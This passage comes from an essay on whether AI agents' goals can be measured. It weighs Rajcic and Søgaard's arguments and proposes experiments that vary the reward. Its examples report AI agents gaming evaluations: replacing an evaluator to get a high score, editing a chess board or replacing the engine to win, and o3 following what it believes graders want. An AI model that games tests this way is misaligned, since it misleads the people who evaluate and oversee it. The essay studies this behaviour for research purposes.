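Arguments from equifinality are particularly at risk from loose descriptions, because a researcher can always find an end that the routes share by making it vague enough. Suppose an agent edits the board in one run and resigns in another. Both actions end the game, so a researcher could call them two routes to ending the game, but almost anything the agent did would fit that description.

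Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. METR's contest task was like this for an agent trying to read the answers, which it had no way to reach, but an agent pursuing a high score could replace the evaluator. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. A badly protected task can resemble this. If nearly anything an agent tries earns full marks, earning them in several ways is no evidence that it was aiming for them.

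They don't expect that examining a model's internals will solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They conclude that different networks can embody the same goal in so many ways that it has no recognisable signature. But this is a hard version of the test, since it looks for one signature across separately trained networks, whereas Anthropic's work on Fable 5 followed a representation within a single model.

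Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that several readings of an agent's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Their examples don't support a conclusion that strong. In the case of the mouse and the cheese, replacing the cheese with other food would show whether the mouse is hungry or wants cheese in particular. Two proposed goals can be tested against each other in any situation where they predict different behavior, and if no such situation exists, calling them the same goal misleads no one.

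Researchers have to establish what end an agent is pursuing before they count the routes to it, and they have to do so by some means other than looking at what the routes have in common. Højmark and colleagues did this for o3 by changing what it believed graders wanted and watching which preference its behaviour followed, but they didn't then block exploits and look for substitutes. The experiments that did block exploits, for example by cutting off the network, mostly assumed that the end was a passing solution.

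For the chess agents, an experimenter would first have to vary what counts as success, for example by rewarding a draw or a loss in fewer than 20 moves, without changing any files. If an agent consistently worked towards whichever result was rewarded, its goal would be reasonably clear, and editing the board and replacing the engine could count as two routes to it. If the agent still gave itself a winning position whatever the reward, the two methods would have no shared goal.
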